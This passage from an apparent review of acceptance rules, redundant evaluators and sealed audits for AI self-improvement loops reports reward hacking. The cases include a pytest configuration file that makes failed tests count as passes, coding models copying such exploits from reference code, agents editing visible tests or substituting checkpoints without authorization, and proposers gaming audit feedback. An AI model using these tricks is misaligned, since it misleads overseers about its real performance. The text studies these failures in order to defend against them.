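Because the proposer receives only accept or reject, its next candidate can depend on the evaluation set in only a limited number of ways. Three rounds with one candidate each can produce only eight histories, whereas revealing the scores could produce endlessly many. For each history, the proposer's next candidate is fixed before anyone looks at the evaluation set, so an ordinary test of that candidate would be valid. Nobody knows in advance which history will occur, so Sun and colleagues divide the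 error budget among all of them.

Suppose the loop is in round t, has accepted p candidates so far, and tests K candidates per round. Each comparison then gets an error allowance of

δ(t, p) = α × w_t × v_p / [C(t − 1, p) × K^(p + 1)]

where C(t − 1, p) is the number of ways in which the p acceptances could fall among the earlier rounds. The factor K^(p + 1) covers which candidate won each time and the choice among K candidates now. The weight w_t spreads the budget over rounds in the same shares as SGM, so it equals 1/[t(t + 1)]. The weight v_p spreads it over the number of earlier acceptances in a similar way, and equals 1/[(p + 1)(p + 2)].

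The smallest gain that the loop can reliably detect is then about

√(2d × ln(2/δ(t, p)) / n)

where n is the number of tasks in the evaluation set and d is the share of tasks on which the two versions differ. For a loop that tests one candidate per round on 2,000 tasks, with an overall error budget of 5% and versions that differ on 10% of tasks, the formula gives:

| Round | Earlier acceptances | Error allowance | Smallest reliable gain |
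|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.0125 | 2.3 points |
| 10 | 0 | 0.00023 | 3.0 points |
| 10 | 3 | 0.00000027 | 4.0 points |
| 100 | 0 | 0.0000025 | 3.7 points |
| 100 | 5 | about 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 5.9 points |

The error allowance shrinks enormously, but the required gain grows slowly because it depends on the square root of a logarithm. Acceptances raise the required gain faster than rejections, since each acceptance multiplies the number of possible histories. With 10,000 tasks, every required gain in the table would be less than half as large. The increase is still a problem for an improvement loop, because later improvements tend to be smaller.

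Some of this increase is unavoidable. Sun and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of rules that accept a candidate when its test statistic passes a threshold, the threshold must rise at a similar rate. Otherwise, a proposer that sees only the accept-or-reject decisions can force a false acceptance. In their construction, the proposer attaches random, useless features to small genuine improvements. Each acceptance indicates that the attached feature happened to do well on the evaluation set. The proposer then combines these features into one candidate that passes despite having no real value. Even one-bit feedback, which the audit scheme SEAL also uses (see the discussion of audits), therefore leaks information about the evaluation set.

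In the main experiment, Qwen2.5-7B proposed changes to a program that predicts forest types from map data, up to eight per round for 200 rounds. Sun and colleagues ran each rule 30 times with evaluation sets of 2,000 and 10,000 examples. They checked every accepted change on 50,000 examples that no rule had used, and counted the acceptance as false if the change did not improve results on those examples. Gains are in percentage points over the starting program.

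| Acceptance rule | False / all, 2,000 examples | Final gain | False / all, 10,000 examples | Final gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest score, if it rose | 75 / 390 | 7.04 | 71 / 426 | 7.19 |
| Paired test at 5% per candidate | 4 / 193 | 6.45 | 3 / 243 | 7.23 |
| 5% split evenly over all 1,600 tests | 0 / 38 | 2.35 | 0 / 194 | 6.90 |
| REUSE | 0 / 97 | 7.02 | 0 / 177 | 7.19 |

REUSE avoided all 75 of the simple rule's false acceptances and lost almost nothing in final performance. But those errors did little lasting damage, because the simple rule finished just as high. Its worst acceptance lowered performance by 0.89 points, and later gains more than made up for it. After 200 rounds of reusing the same evaluation data, the simple rule's scores overstated its final gain by only 0.43 points on the smaller evaluation set and 0.15 on the larger one. Sun and colleagues note that earlier studies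 of benchmark reuse also often found less overfitting than worst-case theory predicts.

The comparison does not isolate the acceptance rule, because REUSE first screened its candidates on 20,000 development examples, ten times the size of the smaller evaluation set, and submitted only promising ones. In a follow-up with the same settings, it used the evaluation set about four times per run, so it used its error budget on very few tests. The other rules tested every candidate in every round. When Sun and colleagues made REUSE test a candidate every round, it accepted 30 changes in 30 runs on the smaller set, compared with 97 before.

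Another experiment ran REUSE with just 500 development examples and a looser screen. The final test then rejected all nine worthless candidates that reached it. Without the test, the loop made six false acceptances in ten runs, although final performance was about the same. The main result thus depends heavily on a large development set, and a loop without one will probably improve more slowly.

### How strict should the rule be?

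ZayxShawn argues that limiting the chance of error in each decision is enough. At a 1% error level, a version that also corrected for the number of tests was so strict that it missed the large planted improvement entirely. Wu et al. and Sun et al. instead limit the chance of any false acceptance in the run.

The SGM experiments give limited support to the stricter position. In the integration problem, testing each candidate at the 5% level on fresh samples also produced no false acceptances. This method reached the same final score as the run-wide budget with slightly fewer evaluations, so all of the improvement came from confirming gains on fresh samples.

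Wu and colleagues then simulated 2,000 runs in each of four settings with a mixture of good, neutral and harmful candidates. The run-wide budget cut the share of runs with a false acceptance from 3.4–4.0% to 0.2% or less. But at least 98.7% of that reduction came from runs that had wrongly accepted only changes with no effect. Even without the budget, no more than one run in 2,000 accepted a harmful change.

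The budget also made final performance worse in all four settings. Where the largest real gains were 0.25 on the simulation's scale, the loop accepted 5.0 good changes per run instead of 5.4. Where they were 0.10, it accepted 0.32 instead of 1.30 and lost about three quarters of the total improvement. Part of this loss comes from a bet size poorly suited to small gains, but a better test would not have recovered all of it. By the tenth test, SGM had a 4.6% chance of confirming a gain of 0.10 within its limit of 512 observations. Wu and colleagues calculate that no test with the same error allowance and limit could have more than a 14.6% chance.

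More data would help, but small gains take many tasks to confirm. Under a deliberately cautious test that Wu and colleagues analyse, an 80% chance of confirming a ten-point gain at the 5% level requires about 1,800 paired tasks, while a two-point gain requires about 45,000. Moving to the tenth share of SGM's budget multiplies either number by only 1.8. The number of tasks needed therefore depends far more on the size of the gain than on the strictness of the rule. If the evaluator can't supply the extra tasks, the loop will miss improvements.

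Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, found such a missed improvement. Their rule requires a large enough gain on tasks the agent currently fails and limits the average change on tasks it already solves. They generated 288 modified harnesses for DS-1000, a benchmark of data-science programming, and tested them on 48 tasks per setting, where only two passed. On separate tasks, about a third of the 288 seemed to meet the same targets, though many probably did so by chance.

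Cai and colleagues therefore reran three of the rejected harnesses that had especially strong results. The new runs confirmed one, which gained at least 5.6 points overall on the separate tasks. In the original test, its estimated contribution from failed tasks was 14.6 points, above the required 5. But with only 48 tasks, the estimate was too uncertain, and its lower confidence bound was 3.8.

The way a rule is written can also stop progress. Cai and colleagues used a rule that counts the whole permitted change on solved tasks as a possible loss. If the designer permits an average change of five points on those tasks, the rule can't approve anything on pass/fail tasks once the agent's failure rate falls below about 4.8%, because even fixing every remaining failure would gain less than the possible loss. They show that measuring each candidate's actual losses removes this limit. But as an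 agent approaches a perfect score, the remaining gains shrink, and any reliable rule needs more evaluations in the worst case.

These results favour testing each decision separately when mistakes are small and later rounds can correct them. The argument is weaker when nearly all candidates are worthless, because most accepted changes are then mistakes even if the test is fairly accurate. Screening candidates on development data before using any confirmation tasks helps a good deal. If a test passes 80% of real improvements and 5% of other changes, raising the share of real improvements among tested candidates from 1% to 30% raises their share among accepted changes from 14% to 87%. A run-wide budget is easier to justify when a single bad acceptance would do serious harm.

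Another approach is to accept a change when its expected gain is positive, given how earlier candidates turned out. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* describes such a Bayesian rule, which estimates the spread of real gains from a pilot run or the loop's own history. Suppose earlier candidates made the system one point worse on average, with a standard deviation of two points, and a new measurement has a standard error of three points. With normal distributions, the expected gain is positive if the measured gain is above 2.25 points. A one-sided test at 5% would require 4.9 points, and the simple rule would accept any measured gain above zero. The Bayesian threshold suits a loop in which wrongly accepting a change does about as much harm as wrongly rejecting one of the same size, but it depends on an accurate estimate from past candidates.

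Changes that seem neutral can also add up to a gradual decline, which Feng, Emerson and Simon called bio-creep in a 2021 study of updates to medical prediction software. Under a non-inferiority rule, an update passes if it is not worse than the current version by more than a small margin. With a margin of one point, ten updates in a row could each lose a point and still pass, leaving the software ten points worse. An improvement loop runs the same risk if it accepts any change whose score does not noticeably fall, as one of the harness-evolution variants described earlier did.

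A designer can catch this decline by comparing the current version with a fixed early one as well as with its immediate predecessor. Sun and colleagues found that the direct comparison with the early version also gives a tighter guarantee of total progress. On 2,000 examples, adding up the guaranteed gains from each acceptance showed an average improvement of at least 0.92 points. Comparing the final program directly with the starting one showed at least 3.10 points, because this method allows for statistical uncertainty once instead of at every step. The actual improvement was 7.02 points.

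### A reliable gain in the wrong score

All these rules test whether the score would rise again on similar tasks. Fresh tasks expose some reward hacking. They would have exposed the C compiler that returned stored outputs, but not the cache policies that kept every entry. With enough tasks, PACE, SGM and REUSE would all accept such a policy over a genuine one, because it would score higher each time.

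*Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes a rule that makes some allowance for this. A candidate passes on a measure that the designer wants to improve if

average measured gain − sampling margin − allowance for evaluator error ≥ smallest worthwhile gain.

It must also show, with the same two deductions, that no protected measure has fallen by more than a set tolerance. If a security test exists, a designer could protect security this way while a coding agent improves its functional score.

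Suppose a candidate gains six points, the sampling margin is two points and the allowance for evaluator error is three. Subtracting both leaves one point, which is just enough if the required gain is one point. Running more tasks would shrink the sampling margin but not the allowance for evaluator error. The designer can set that allowance by applying a stricter check to a sample of accepted changes.

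## How much does redundant evaluation help?

A loop can repeat a measurement to reduce random noise, or keep a population of candidates instead of a single incumbent so that one wrong decision does less harm. It can also score each candidate with several evaluators, which can reduce blind spots and reward hacking, but only where the evaluators make different mistakes. No form of redundancy helps if something alters the scores after the evaluators return them.

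### Repeating a measurement

Suppose one evaluation has a random error with a standard deviation of six points, and the evaluator also overrates the candidate by three points. The typical total error (the root mean square) is 6.7 points after one evaluation, 4.2 after averaging four, and 3.4 after averaging sixteen. Averaging 64 reduces it only to 3.1, because the three-point bias remains.

Evolutionary algorithms, which search by repeatedly varying and selecting candidates, face such a bias when an easily computed approximation replaces a measurement that takes more resources. Jin and Branke (2005) conclude in their survey, *Evolutionary Optimization in Uncertain Environments*, that the search then has to use the original measurement at least some of the time.

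For the same number of attempts, the loop also gets a more precise score by adding new tasks than by repeating the same ones. Suppose an agent with a true accuracy of 70% tries 100 tasks, and half of the variance in its score comes from the agent's randomness and half from the choice of tasks. One attempt at each task gives a standard error of 4.6 percentage points, and four attempts at each reduce it to 3.6. Spending the same 400 attempts on 400 different tasks reduces it to 2.3.

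Measuring each candidate more carefully leaves less computing time for trying others. Fitzpatrick and Grefenstette (1988), in *Genetic Algorithms in Noisy Environments*, examined this trade-off in theory and in a case study on aligning digital images. They found that less accurate evaluations can sometimes make the search more efficient.

### Keeping a population

A large population usually contains many similar candidates, so an unlucky score for one matters less if others like it score well. Jin and Branke call this implicit averaging. The studies they review have conflicting results on whether extra evaluations are better used to enlarge the population or to measure each candidate again. The better choice depends on the algorithm and the problem.

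Antipov, Doerr and Ivanova (2024), in *Already Moderate Population Sizes Provably Yield Strong Robustness to Noise*, proved that trying more candidates per round helps an algorithm tolerate noise on a simple problem. The algorithm tries to turn a string of n bits into all ones, and each string is scored by its number of ones. Noise randomly flips bits before the evaluator counts them. If the algorithm tries one altered copy per round, it tolerates noise only about once every n/log n rounds. If it tries a number of copies proportional to log n and compares the best with the current string, noise can affect a fixed share of all evaluations, and the running time still grows with n at the same rate as without noise. For n = 1,000, the natural logarithm is about seven, but the proof doesn't specify the constant that multiplies it.

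Re-evaluating the incumbent can do harm. *Evolutionary Algorithms Are Significantly More Robust to Noise When They Ignore It* (Antipov and Doerr, 2024) studies a problem in which the score is the number of ones before the first zero. Suppose a string starts with 900 ones and noise flips the 201st bit during re-evaluation. The string now scores 200, and a candidate with a true score of 300 can replace it. An algorithm that kept the stored score of 900 would reject that candidate.

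Antipov and Doerr proved that keeping the incumbent's stored score lets the search succeed even if noise affects half of all evaluations. If the search instead re-evaluates the incumbent every round, it tolerates a noise rate only on the order of log n/n², or several evaluations in a million for a string of 1,000 bits.

Noise on this problem rarely makes a string look better than it is, so this result need not contradict the earlier example, in which a lucky stored score made the loop reject better candidates. A benchmark score is about as likely to be too high as too low. The algorithm also discards the old score when it measures again, but an improvement loop would probably do better to average the old and new measurements.

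The proofs also assume that the noise in each evaluation is independent. If a fault in the evaluator rewards every program that exploits it, a larger population makes the search more likely to find the fault, and selection then spreads the exploit.

Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) observed this kind of spread among coding agents in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*. Their evaluator used pytest, a common Python testing program with known weaknesses. For example, a submission could include a configuration file that made pytest report failed tests as passes. The researchers trained small open models until the models exploited these weaknesses, then gave some of the resulting submissions to other agents as reference code for different tasks.

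When shown three reference submissions from a model that mainly used the configuration file, Gemini 3.1 Pro cheated in 69% of its own submissions and Claude Opus 4.7 in 52%. With ten references, the rates were 77% and 85%. GPT-5.5 stayed below 1%. But when it had three references and could revise failed attempts using the evaluator's feedback, it cheated on about 15% of the tasks it had initially failed. The researchers deliberately trained the models that supplied the references to cheat, so these rates don't measure how often exploits arise on their own. But AlphaEvolve and similar loops also show the proposer earlier high-scoring programs, so an exploit could spread there in the same way.

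Hu and colleagues derived a condition for an exploit to spread. While exploits are rare, each round multiplies their share of the passing programs by about

R = kθ / u

where k is the number of reference programs an agent sees, θ is the chance that it adopts the exploit when one of them contains it, and u is its success rate when none does. Suppose k is 5 and θ is 10%. If agents solve 40% of tasks without an exploit to copy, R is 1.25 and the exploit spreads. If they solve 80%, R is 0.63 and it dies out. Exploits therefore spread more easily on hard tasks, where few genuine solutions compete with them. In some chains of Gemini 3.1 Pro agents working on hard tasks, cheating became more common after the original model had left, and the comments justifying it became more persuasive.

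In another experiment, an agent wrote a final program after reading submissions from one cheating agent and three clean ones. The final program often cheated with some models when no clean submission had passed the evaluator, but almost never when one had. Keeping a good genuine program in the population can therefore help, if something other than the score distinguishes it from the exploit. The cache-policy search described earlier selected by score alone and lost its genuine policy.

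### Several evaluators with shared errors

In the 1950s John von Neumann showed that a machine made of unreliable parts can compute reliably if it runs several copies of each part and takes majority votes. The parts must fail rarely enough, and their failures must be independent. Majority voting can make evaluation more reliable too. If five independent judges are each right 80% of the time, their majority is right about 94% of the time.

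Shared errors remove much of this benefit. If every pair of judges has the same correlation ρ between their errors, averaging k judges is as precise as averaging

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent ones. At ρ = 0.5, five judges are worth 1.7 independent judges, and no number is worth more than two.

The accuracy of a majority vote also depends on how often the judges are wrong together. Suppose that half the time all the judges return the same verdict, and otherwise they judge independently, with each judge right 80% of the time in both cases. Their errors then have a correlation of 0.5. A majority vote of five judges is right 87% of the time, and even an unlimited number of judges would reach only 90%.

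Engineers have long known that redundant systems can share faults. Hardware parts that wear out often fail independently, but *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* notes that the same cannot be assumed of software design faults. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs for a simplified anti-missile system, all from the same specification. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random acceptance tests, because a shared set might have filtered out common faults. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a carefully checked reference program.

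Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of inputs. If the failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed together on about 127 inputs, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). They failed together on 1,255 inputs, and on some of these eight programs failed at once. Knight and Leveson had suspected that people tend to make the same mistakes on the hard parts of a problem, and the students gave very similar answers when asked which parts were hardest.

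Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI coding agents from five vendors in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026). The agents wrote 23 programs in each of three languages, though 21 of the 69 failed the acceptance test. Shape of Code gives the expected and observed numbers of inputs on which two or more programs failed:

| Programs | Expected if independent | Observed |
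|---|---|---|
| Students, Pascal | 127 | 1,255 |
| Agents, Pascal | 6 | 426 |
| Agents, Python | 57 | 424 |
| Agents, Rust | 6 | 424 |

The almost identical counts in the three languages suggest that the agents made the same few mistakes in each, perhaps because they all worked from one specification. Redundancy can still help when versions share mistakes. In the original experiment, coincident failures affected only about one input in 800, and the 2026 replication cites later work by Hatton showing that multiple versions can improve reliability without being independent. But a designer cannot calculate the improvement by multiplying the individual failure rates. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't establish independence at the level of reliability life-critical software requires.

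Language models used as judges also share many errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The correct answer for each of 1,000 items was the majority opinion of 100 people. The average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.39, so the nine were worth about 2.2 independent judges. Their majority vote was right on 72.0% of items, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. The predicted figure for independent judges with the same individual error patterns was 94%. All nine agreed on 319 items and were wrong on 9.1% of them.

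Using models from different companies made little difference. The average correlation was about 0.44 within a model family and 0.39 between families, and the three most similar pairs all came from different families. Rewording the prompt had almost no effect, but asking the judges to reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.46.

Many of the items were ambiguous even to people, which may exaggerate the judges' lack of independence. But the nine judges were equivalent to only 2.7 independent ones on items where at least 80% of people agreed, and to about two on a task with fixed correct answers, choosing the better of two responses. Newer models may behave differently. Kohli also cites a 2025 study by Kim and colleagues of more than 350 models, which agreed on wrong answers 60% of the time on some benchmarks.

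Judges may also favour their own output, or output from similar models. Goel, Strüber and colleagues reported in 2025 that model judges gave higher scores to models whose errors resembled their own, even after allowing for accuracy. Some self-preference is justified, because a strong model's answers are often better. Using tasks with checkable answers, Chen, Wei and colleagues found in 2025 that strong models usually favoured their own answers when those were correct, but that the bias persisted when those answers were wrong.

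If the same model wrote both the incumbent and the candidate, self-preference may largely cancel when it compares them. It is more likely to cause false acceptances when the model compares its own candidate with an incumbent written by a person or a very different model. (Training a judge against self-preference belongs with the question of changing the evaluator.)

### Combining the verdicts

The rule for combining verdicts determines whether additional evaluators mainly prevent false acceptances or false rejections. The table assumes that 5% of proposals are improvements and that there are three evaluators like the one in the earlier example, each of which passes 80% of real improvements and 10% of other changes. It compares the results when their errors are independent with the results when all three return the same verdict half the time.

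| Rule | Errors | Bad changes accepted | Improvements rejected | Improvements among accepted changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One evaluator | – | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| Majority of three | Independent | 2.8% | 10.4% | 63% |
| All three must approve | Independent | 0.1% | 48.8% | 96% |
| Majority of three | Half shared | 6.4% | 15.2% | 41% |
| All three must approve | Half shared | 5.1% | 34.4% | 41% |

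Requiring unanimous approval removes almost all false acceptances when the evaluators' errors are independent, but it also rejects nearly half of the real improvements. When the evaluators share errors, it rejects more than twice as many real improvements as a majority vote does, without making the accepted changes any more likely to be improvements. If the search finds a candidate that all three evaluators wrongly approve, both rules will accept it.

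Averaging uses more information than a vote because it accounts for how high each score is. It works well against independent noise, but one badly wrong score can outweigh the others. Suppose a candidate needs 60 points and an exploit earns 100 from one evaluator and 45 from each of two others. The average is about 63, so the candidate passes, although a majority vote or a minimum-score rule would reject it. With the same threshold for every evaluator, the minimum rule is equivalent to unanimous approval, so it too rejects many real improvements when the scores are noisy.

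An evaluator with a veto can block a candidate but cannot approve one. Vetoes suit requirements that should be met regardless of gains elsewhere. The memory limit that Poudel and colleagues added to their evaluator worked this way. Each veto needs a low false-alarm rate, especially when there are several. Five independent vetoes that each wrongly block 5% of improvements would together block about 23% of them.

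The loop also needs a safe default for when evaluators disagree. Knight and Leveson describe a Swedish railway system that ran two programs and turned the signals red if their results differed. In an improvement loop, the usual equivalent is to keep the incumbent, which does little harm if the incumbent works and the proposer can easily suggest something else.

Studies in 2023 tested several rules for combining the scores of multiple reward models. Coste, Anwar and colleagues repeated the over-optimization experiments of Gao and colleagues using ensembles whose members differed only in their random seeds. When they used the ensemble to pick the best of many answers, taking the lowest score or subtracting a penalty for disagreement almost eliminated the fall in true quality that had appeared as optimization continued. The same rules reduced the fall in reinforcement learning. Eisenstein, Nagpal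 and colleagues found that ensembles reduced reward hacking but didn't eliminate it, because sometimes every member made the same mistake. Ensembles whose members were pretrained separately did better than those whose members differed only in fine-tuning.

Another approach is to give better evaluators more weight. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) describes Weaver, which combines reward models and model judges. It estimates their accuracy largely from how they agree and disagree, so it needs few labelled answers. When Weaver chose among multiple answers from Llama 3.3 70B, average accuracy was 87.7%, about the same as OpenAI's o3-mini, a more heavily trained reasoning model.

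Weaver still fell well short of a perfect verifier in tests with a smaller model. On one set of college-level questions, curves fitted to the results level off at about 84% accuracy for Weaver and 72% for a majority vote among the model's own answers. A perfect verifier, which would pick a correct answer whenever the model had produced one, would reach about 99%.

Kohli's results were less encouraging. Established weighting methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the actual panel and a panel of independent judges, even though one method used the correct answers to set its weights. A method that infers judges' accuracy from their agreement scored 70.7% on the main dataset, below the 72.0% of a simple majority vote, probably because shared mistakes made the judges look reliable. These results aren't directly comparable with Weaver's, because Weaver selects among many answers and its gain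 is relative to using the model alone. Weaver's answers also came from ordinary sampling, whereas a loop that optimizes candidates against the combined score may find ones that score well because of errors its verifiers share.

### Getting evaluators that fail differently

Minor variations between evaluators are unlikely to make their errors independent. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) concluded that small differences in how programmers work would do little to reduce shared failures. Knight and Leveson had earlier criticized an experiment that used specifications in three languages, because one person wrote them all. Asking one model to judge under three differently worded prompts has much the same weakness.

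Evaluators that examine different evidence are more promising. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026) compared held-out tests, which check what a program does, with model judges, which read its code. Three commercial coding agents attempted 154 difficult contest problems in a workspace where they could read and edit the visible tests. The researchers held out 30% of the tests for each problem, up to ten.

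Fourteen submissions passed every visible test but failed at least one held-out test. On review, seven were reward hacking and three used shortcuts that did not solve the general problem. The other four were honest attempts that ran too slowly or failed to handle an unusual case. The held-out tests also missed three shortcuts by Claude Code, because they were drawn from the same pool as the visible tests and were just as poorly chosen.

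The judges received the problem and the final code, but not the test results. On problems with sound tests, GPT-5 raised one false alarm and missed no known case of cheating. On the nine problems with faulty or overly strict tests, it raised two false alarms and missed two cases.

This evidence is limited because it includes only 12 examples of reward hacking, and people mainly reviewed submissions that an automated method had flagged. Gabor and colleagues also note that judges did much worse in another study on SWE-bench, where the code is larger and more complex. Still, the comparison shows why the methods complement each other. A judge can detect code that returns a fixed answer for every large input, even if that answer is correct in every test. Running the program can reveal a timeout or an unhandled case that the judge missed.

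Attempted attacks, measurements of memory use, and tests written from a separate reading of the requirements can add evidence. It matters more that evaluators miss different errors than that their code differs. For generated programs, *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) separately measures how different the code looks and how much reliability improves when several versions run together.

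Evaluators should also reach their verdicts separately. Hu and colleagues tested model verifiers that read each submission and accepted or rejected it. The verifiers blocked most cheating, but most of them let more through when they saw that the submission had passed the faulty evaluator. The strictest verifiers also rejected some genuine solutions.

A designer can decide whether to add another evaluator by testing it on bad candidates that the existing ones accepted. In the earlier example, a single evaluator passed 95 bad proposals out of 950. A second test suite might reject 90% of bad proposals overall but only 10 of those 95. A simple memory check that rejects 40 of the 95 would be more useful, even if it catches few other mistakes. The designer should repeat this test as the search continues, and can hide some checks from the loop so that the proposer cannot easily learn to satisfy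 them.

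## What makes an audit independent, and how well do audits work?

A hidden check gradually becomes less useful if the proposer can choose the test cases, read them, or see enough scores to work them out, because the loop then starts optimizing for the check too. An audit is a check designed to prevent this. A re-scoring audit runs the candidate on evidence that the loop does not control. An inspection examines the change itself for edits that make the scores or records misleading.

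Re-scoring an agent and inspecting edits can each miss what the other finds. Suppose an edit makes the harness record a perfect score whatever the agent does. Re-scoring outside the harness would reveal that performance had not improved, and an inspector could also find the edit responsible. But an edit that looks reasonable can make a game-playing program lose its skill, and nobody would know without running the program.

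### Agents that write their own tests

Guo, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents*, studied what happens without an outside check. Language models wrote programs to play Atari games, and in each of ten rounds, a model revised both its program and the tests used to evaluate it. A separate evaluation, hidden from the models, measured how well the programs played under slightly different conditions, such as a chance that the game would repeat the previous action.

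The team paired seven models with five games. In all 35 combinations, the final program scored at least 0.70 out of 1 on the model's own tests, but 15 of the programs played worse than random. Six of those 15 were Pong programs that did only slightly worse, losing by the maximum 21 points when random play loses by 20.7. Excluding Pong, nine of 28 programs played worse than random.

Some models never found a good program, and others found one but then ruined it with later edits while their tests kept passing. A model that misunderstands a game can cause this without cheating, by building the same misunderstanding into the program and its tests.

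Demanding better tests from the model does not always help. Guo and colleagues tried two such rules on the game Breakout. One let the model change its tests only by making them stricter, and the other required each program to beat a trivial program. Under each rule, four of six models finished with worse programs than they did with no protection. These rules can fail because a model can write strict tests for situations that rarely arise, and a program can beat a trivial program while playing much worse than its predecessor.

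### How SEAL works

The team's method, the Sealed Exogenous Acceptance Loop (SEAL), lets the model keep its tests for debugging, but those tests no longer determine what the loop adopts. In each round, the model submits a candidate program and a revised set of tests. The harness rejects the submission if it fails basic validity checks. Otherwise, it records the result of the model's tests and then runs a sealed audit, in which the incumbent and the candidate each play the same hidden game instances several times.

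If b is the incumbent's average audit score and c is the candidate's, the harness accepts the candidate when

c ≥ b − max(δ_min, ρ|b|)

where ρ is a permitted relative loss and δ_min is a minimum allowance for small scores. With ρ = 5%, a δ_min of 0.5 and an incumbent that scores 20, any candidate that scores at least 19 passes. If the candidate passes, its program and tests replace the old ones. If it fails, the loop keeps both the old program and the old tests. The model learns only whether the harness accepted its submission.

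Four conditions make this work, and each prevents a particular failure:

| Condition | Failure it prevents |
|---|---|
| The harness fixes the audit's tasks and settings | The agent chooses easy ones |
| The agent cannot see the tasks, settings or scores | The agent adapts its program to them |
| The audit returns only "accept" or "reject" | The audit score becomes a new target |
| The loop keeps the incumbent when a candidate clearly regresses | The loop detects a regression but adopts it anyway |

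The acceptance rule blocks clear regressions but does not require improvement. It therefore allows bio-creep, the gradual decline described earlier, unless the designer also compares each candidate with a fixed early version. With ρ = 5%, ten losses of the full 5% in a row would leave about 60% of the original score.

### How much the audit adds

On Breakout, all six models finished with better programs under SEAL than with no protection. For Gemini-3-Flash, the average score over three runs was 30.0 with SEAL and 7.9 without protection. However, the number of proposals differed between methods, so some of the gain may have come from extra searching.

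Guo and colleagues therefore ran a smaller comparison with equal numbers of proposals. It included a gate that could also keep the incumbent, but relied on the model's own tests instead of a hidden audit. The final scores were:

| Model | No protection | Self-test gate | SEAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 12.2 | 16.4 | 16.2 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 9.9 | 17.6 | 20.8 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 1.3 | 1.6 | 2.5 |
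| GPT-5.5 | 7.5 | 19.9 | 22.0 |
| Average | 7.7 | 13.9 | 15.4 |

The self-test gate achieved about 80% of SEAL's average gain, so most of the benefit here came from being able to keep a good existing program. Programs reached similar peaks under all three methods, but without protection they finished 6.9 points below their peak on average, compared with 0.5 under the self-test gate and 0.4 under SEAL.

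The hidden audit's contribution is harder to estimate because its 1.5-point advantage over the self-test gate comes from four models in what the team calls a pilot, and could be chance. But the self-test gate was less dependable in the first comparison, where it did better than no protection for only two of the five models that finished in time. SEAL also improved the final score in nine of twelve comparisons on three other games, and tied in two.

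Re-scoring can accept a worse program, as happened in one run with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. SEAL accepted a new program that scored 14.2 on the audit, compared with 12.7 for the previous program. On the separate deployment evaluation, however, the new program scored 13.8 and the previous one 17.6. SEAL then rejected 19 more candidates, so the loop ended with the worse program. The audit's hidden games were a limited sample and ranked the two programs in the wrong order, without any interference from the agent.

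The researchers noticed this mistake only because they had kept a third evaluation that was not used to accept changes. As a general practice, Pu and colleagues recommend using separate evidence for developing changes, accepting them and reporting results. They advise running the reporting tests on disposable copies of the system and withholding the results from the search for the whole run. They also stress tracking where each artifact came from, because agents on one benchmark substituted model checkpoints without authorization. An audit gives no protection if the version it scored is not the one put into use.

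### A limit on evidence from the agent

Guo and colleagues prove a limit on how far cleverer analysis of the agent's own tests, logs and explanations can replace hidden tests.

Let P₊ be the probability distribution of everything the agent can see when its candidate is sound, and P₋ the distribution when the candidate is a regression. The total variation distance, TV, is the largest difference between the probabilities that P₊ and P₋ give to any one event. One such event is "this evidence leads the rule to accept". If the rule wrongly rejects sound candidates with probability α and wrongly accepts regressions with probability β, this event has probability 1 − α under P₊ and β under P₋. The difference cannot exceed TV, so

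α + β ≥ 1 − TV.

The difference (1 − α) − β is Youden's index J, introduced earlier for evaluators that pass or fail candidates. So no acceptance rule based on this evidence can have a J above TV.

Suppose the only evidence is whether a candidate passes the agent's tests, and 98% of sound candidates and 94% of regressions pass. The total variation distance (TV) is then 0.04, so the false-rejection and false-acceptance rates must add up to at least 96%. Accepting every candidate that passes gives rates of 2% and 94%. A stricter rule can accept fewer regressions only by rejecting more sound candidates.

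The limit is severe only when good and bad candidates produce similar evidence. The self-test gate's results in the matched comparison suggest that an agent's own tests can sometimes distinguish them fairly well. The same inequality applies after a designer adds an external audit, which helps only if its results differ between good and bad candidates. For example, an audit that used hidden copies of the agent's easy tests would be outside the agent's control but would give the designer almost no information.

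### Does it matter if the loop sees audit scores?

Guo and colleagues also tried a version of SEAL that revealed the audit scores after a rejection. Final performance was worse for five of the six models and unchanged for the sixth. The largest drop was from 35.1 to 12.7 for Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro, but that model's three runs under ordinary SEAL spanned about 52 points, so the size of the harm is very uncertain.

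Deliberate attacks give clearer evidence. Mittal and Gupta (2026), in *Signed Compression Progress on a Sealed Audit is Goodhart-Resistant*, let a search repeatedly query one audit set and receive exact scores. In all 20 runs, the gap between apparent and real improvement exceeded 1.64 on their scale, the limit their theory gives for a well-behaved audit. The average gap was 3.24. The gap stayed below the limit when the audit drew a fresh subset for each query, rounded its scores, released a score only when a candidate set a clear new record, or answered only once.

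Ordinary searches may not exploit scores nearly as much. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) had Claude-based agents develop machine-learning models for eight tasks, including image classification and language modelling. The agents showed no sign of overfitting when given exact validation scores. When the researchers told them only whether each model beat the previous best, the final models did as well or slightly better on all eight tasks.

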